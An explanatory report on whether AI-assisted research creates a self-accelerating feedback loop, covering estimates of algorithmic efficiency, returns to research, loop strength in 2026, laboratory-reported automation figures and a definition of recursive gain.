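Economists can try to measure the feedback loop in AI research while it is forming, whereas historians have to piece together most such loops from poor records. AI systems now help people write and test the software for the next generation of systems. Better software makes those systems more capable, or lets the same computers run more copies of them. Whether this loop could speed up by itself depends on how fast AI software improves, how much research each improvement takes, and how much AI systems add to the research.

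### Algorithmic efficiency

*Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little computing AI software needs to reach a given capability. If a new method reaches the same test score with a third of the computing, efficiency has tripled. Genewein and colleagues give the example of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system. The computing needed to match it has since fallen about threefold a year, mostly through many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. Cunningham and colleagues use GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The time needed to train a model that predicts text equally well fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

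Estimates of the overall pace vary widely. For *pretraining*, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold in the largest training runs, while Anson Ho and colleagues found threefold growth. Estimates that cover more than pretraining include 3.5-fold, sixfold and tenfold a year. Over five years, software would become about eight times as efficient at 1.5-fold a year and 100,000 times as efficient at tenfold a year.

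Researchers usually calculate software efficiency the way economists calculate productivity, by taking the rise in capability that extra computing cannot explain. If they misjudge the amount of computing, their efficiency figure will therefore be wrong too. Such mistakes are likely because outsiders have had little data since 2024 on the computing used for new models.

Gundlach's finding about scale raises a deeper problem. If new methods help large training runs most, part of what looks like better software depends on having more computers. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

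capability = T × (the smaller of A and T)

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the amount of computing used for training. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect until T rises too. An automated laboratory with a fixed stock of computers would stall, however good its ideas were.

They also suggest a less pessimistic reading. Laboratories may have looked for methods that suit large training runs because they expected to have more computers every year. If they stopped getting more computers, they might look for methods that make better use of the ones they had.

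### Returns to software research

In 2024, Ege Erdil and colleagues studied past progress in software, and in 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson took up the question for AI. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both studies imply that a fixed number of human researchers could not make software progress accelerate. But Eth and Davidson focused mainly on the case where AI does all the research, in which the returns to research, λ/β, need only exceed 1 for progress to accelerate.

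A 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill gave central estimates of returns between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates that after full automation, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if returns stayed at that level and no bottleneck appeared.

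These returns are well below the 5 for computer chips and well above the 0.3 for the American economy. They are close enough to 1 that the result depends on how research effort is defined. Suppose that efficiency triples in a year while a laboratory's staff doubles and its computing triples. Counting only staff gives returns of about 1.6, but if computing makes up nearly all of the research effort, the returns are close to 1. Leaving out computing is hard to justify, because about 90% of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides the final training of its products.

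In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied whether more researchers could make up for a shortage of computing. They compared how much of each AI companies used as the relative prices of the two changed. If companies readily switch to whichever becomes cheaper, one can probably replace the other, and automated researchers could make progress without more computers.

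Their results were inconclusive. Much depends on whether researchers need larger experiments as the leading models grow. A laboratory with enough computing power for 100 experiments can run only ten if each has to be ten times as large. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software alone could not produce an explosion if the size of experiments has to keep pace with the largest training runs. Small experiments may reveal little about large models, but researchers already use very small experiments to make useful predictions.

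Automated researchers might also duplicate more work than human ones do, which would lower λ. Sunehag cites an analysis by Toby Ord of OpenAI's results on a computer security test. To reach the same score as one agent, four agents needed about twice as many *tokens* (the pieces of text that a model produces) in total, and sixteen needed about four times as many. If every agent works at the same speed, four finish in half the time and sixteen in a quarter of the time, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.5. Research may be easier or harder to divide among agents than security tests are.

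### The strength of the loop in 2026

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used the available figures to estimate how strong the loop already was. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. In their model, more research makes software more efficient, more efficient software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research. Progress accelerates by itself if

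returns to research × index units gained per log unit of efficiency × extra research effort per index unit > 1

A log unit is a 2.72-fold increase. The extra research effort is a fraction, so 0.15 means 15%.

One estimate puts the returns to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The growth in research effort is an average of the growth in staff and computing, weighted by spending. Outsiders don't know how laboratories divide their spending, but this hardly affects the average because the two inputs grew at similar rates.

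The index rises by about 6.5 units for each natural-log unit of software efficiency, or about 4.5 units for each doubling. These estimates come from comparing models trained with different amounts of computing, and they assume that more efficient software has the same effect as more computing.

With these two values, each extra unit on the index has to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%, to meet the condition. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one unit higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

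Nobody has measured that effect directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from a longer period. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 units higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 units is about 9% per unit, compounded.

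The loop therefore has a strength of about 0.09 × 6.5, or roughly 0.6. If an outside discovery makes software 10% more efficient, the resulting improvement in AI eventually yields about another 6%, then 3.6%, then 2.2% and so on, for a total approaching 25%. If the number of people and computers stopped growing, progress would slow.

A loop of this strength would still greatly speed up AI research, though the acceleration would not be self-sustaining. If the numbers of people and computers kept increasing at a steady rate, software would eventually improve about two and a half times as fast as it would without the loop.

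### How much the guesses matter

The fourfold gain is the least certain input. It is the engineers' own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed technical workers and found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Both figures describe only people's work, and research also needs experiments, which may not get any faster. The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 units come from a comparison of two other models.

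The pace of software progress is almost as uncertain. The table shows the same calculation for several published estimates of that pace, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Returns to research | Loop strength if AI made research 4 times as productive | Loop strength if AI made research twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
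| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3-fold (used by Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The loop's strength exceeds 1 only under the most favourable combination, so the conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is fairly robust. But the strength could plausibly be anywhere between 0.1 and 1.2. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently, which would lower the returns. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

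The 9% figure is also an average over a period in which AI probably became more useful. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight of the 16 units added nothing and the last eight made research four times as productive, the recent gain would be about 19% per unit, which is above the threshold. If the last eight only doubled productivity, the gain would be about 9% per unit, which is below it.

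Other evidence suggests that the loop is getting stronger. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The rapid growth in OpenAI's use of coding models suggests its researchers find them increasingly valuable. Chan and colleagues also write that the gains are probably approaching the threshold, but they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it is not independent evidence.

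Early gains might not last. If AI improves only some parts of the software, the other parts will become bottlenecks. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think temporary bursts of progress are very likely.

Even a lasting acceleration might be narrow. AI could become extremely good at finding faster algorithms, where a computer can quickly check each attempt, without improving as much at work that is harder to judge. Software progress could then accelerate with little effect on the rest of the economy.

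### More AI researchers or more capable ones

Most of these calculations treat a large number of weak researchers as equal to a smaller number of strong ones. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible because no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing.

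If AI can do half the tasks in a laboratory, even unlimited AI labour could raise research output to only about six times what the human staff could produce alone. If AI can do 90%, the limit rises to about 370 times. Both figures assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. More efficient software brings research closer to these limits but cannot raise them.

Making AI capable of more tasks also achieves little by itself, because the same amount of AI labour is spread across more tasks. If a laboratory has 100 people and enough computing power to do the work of another 100, its output cannot exceed that of 200 researchers, even if AI can do every task.

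An explosion therefore needs returns above 1 on both measures. For efficiency, the return is the percentage rise in the supply of AI labour for each 1% increase in research effort. For capability, it is the percentage rise, for the same increase in effort, in the limit that the remaining human tasks impose. Tadepalli estimated capability from METR's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The calculation assumes that, of the tasks longer than any given length, a constant fraction are also longer than twice that length. If the fraction is 70%, each doubling of the time horizon removes 30% of the tasks that only people can do.

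| | Estimated returns | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

Both central estimates exceed 1, but the estimate for efficiency is only slightly above it. Tadepalli then ran the model many times with different plausible inputs, and 49% of the runs produced an explosion. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of them. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Better knowledge of this growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than for all the other inputs combined.

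The 49% figure describes the model and its inputs and should not be read as the real-world probability of an explosion. The model leaves out shortages of computing for training and experiments, and it assumes that recent relationships continue indefinitely. The result is also compatible with a loop that is too weak to cause an explosion today, because Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate as AI took over more tasks, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop with the tasks AI already does.

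### Capability trends and their causes

If the loop had become strong, AI capabilities should have started to improve faster. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Since then it has risen at a fairly steady 14 or 15 units a year. The speedup came before Anthropic released Claude Code, when AI still gave researchers little measurable help, so coding agents are unlikely to have caused it.

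Growth in computing and ordinary research can explain the steady pace since then. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year chips provide about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together these raise *effective compute*, the amount of computing adjusted for better software, roughly tenfold a year. The index rises 6.5 units per log unit of effective compute, so tenfold growth adds 15 units a year, almost exactly what Epoch AI observed. More than half of that gain comes from additional computing.

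The close match is partly luck, since all these figures are rough, and it doesn't show that AI contributed nothing. If ideas were getting harder to find, help from AI could have kept progress steady, much as better computers have helped engineers cope with increasingly complicated chips. But a strong feedback loop isn't needed to explain the index since 2024.

METR's time horizons look more like an acceleration. They have doubled every four to seven months, and the doubling has been faster in recent years. However, METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that level, so the newest part of the curve is the least certain. It is also unclear how much more useful an AI system becomes when its time horizon doubles. If a model fails half of its eight-hour tasks, a person may still have to check all of them.

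Even if AI progress were clearly accelerating, the cause would be uncertain, because the inputs have grown so quickly. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- or threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a way to separate the effects of this growth from those of feedback. Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by how many people each infected person infects. Burtsev's *recursive reproduction number* similarly compares the strength of the feedback from each improvement in AI with how much harder the next improvement becomes. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. In the simplest version of the model, making researchers more productive speeds up progress without changing this number.

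Better AI may bring in some of the money for staff and chips, which would make that money part of a wider loop. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still fund most of their spending, based on what they expect AI to do in the future. The link between better AI and more funding could therefore weaken suddenly if those expectations changed, even if the technology kept improving.

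### What the laboratories report

AI companies' own figures suggest a much larger change than the capability index does. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. By August 2026, AI was doing 26% of the company's research and development under only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March, although Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Anthropic also reports that each engineer added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

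These are measures of activity, and an eightfold rise in code can mean a much smaller rise in progress. If writing code took a third of researchers' time and AI made it eight times as fast, the work as a whole would become only about 1.4 times as fast. Some of the extra code may also be less valuable, since people write more code when it takes less effort.

Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its own pace of progress. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that OpenAI's models have improved little on real research tasks. Chan and colleagues write that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Such failures matter because a few tasks that AI cannot do may hold up the rest of the work.

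The laboratories' figures are good evidence that AI has taken over a large part of coding, but weaker evidence about feedback, which depends on how much sooner a better model arrives as a result. A company could measure feedback more directly by giving some teams a newer model and others an older one, then comparing their research results.

### Recursive gain

In October 2026, Sunehag published a strict definition of recursive self-improvement. It leads to a test of whether each system lets further improvement happen with fewer resources, rather than whether progress is getting faster. Sunehag uses the term positive *recursive gain* for cases where further improvement takes fewer resources with a successor than with the system that helped to build it.

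Recursive gain has to be measured relative to the system making the improvement. Suppose an AI system needs 100 hours of computer time to produce a successor that is 10% better. Recursive gain requires the successor to make itself another 10% better in less than 100 hours. Repeating the original step in 50 hours would show only that an old problem had become easier.

In a fully automated laboratory with a fixed number of computers running at full capacity, the condition for recursive gain is close to the usual condition for acceleration. If each doubling of efficiency takes less computer time than the last, it also finishes sooner, and the feedback exponent p is above 1. The two conditions can differ when the laboratory can buy more computers. If the next improvement takes 150 hours of computer time instead of 100, but the laboratory has three times as many computers, it can finish in half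 the time, so progress accelerates without recursive gain.

Sunehag also recommends counting human and machine work separately. For example, one improvement might take 1,000 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of computer time, and the next might take 500 and 50,000. If human work was causing the delay, the laboratory moves faster even though the machines do five times as much. This may describe AI companies today, since they use far more computing to run coding models than they used to. The pace could then rise only until computing became the scarce input.

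Nobody has published a measurement of recursive gain across several generations of leading AI models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR that gives some idea of how AI agents' returns change as they do more work. METR had agents look for faster ways to train NanoGPT, a small language model. People had already competed to do this, and METR estimated from interviews that each 1% improvement cost about $2,500 of human labour. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars.

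The agents seem to have found the easy improvements and then failed to find more, while people could still make progress by spending more. The agents' curve comes from a single run on a small and unusually well-studied program, so it is weak evidence of how quickly newer models would reach the same limit. To test for recursive gain, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with successive models and check whether each could find comparable further improvements for less.
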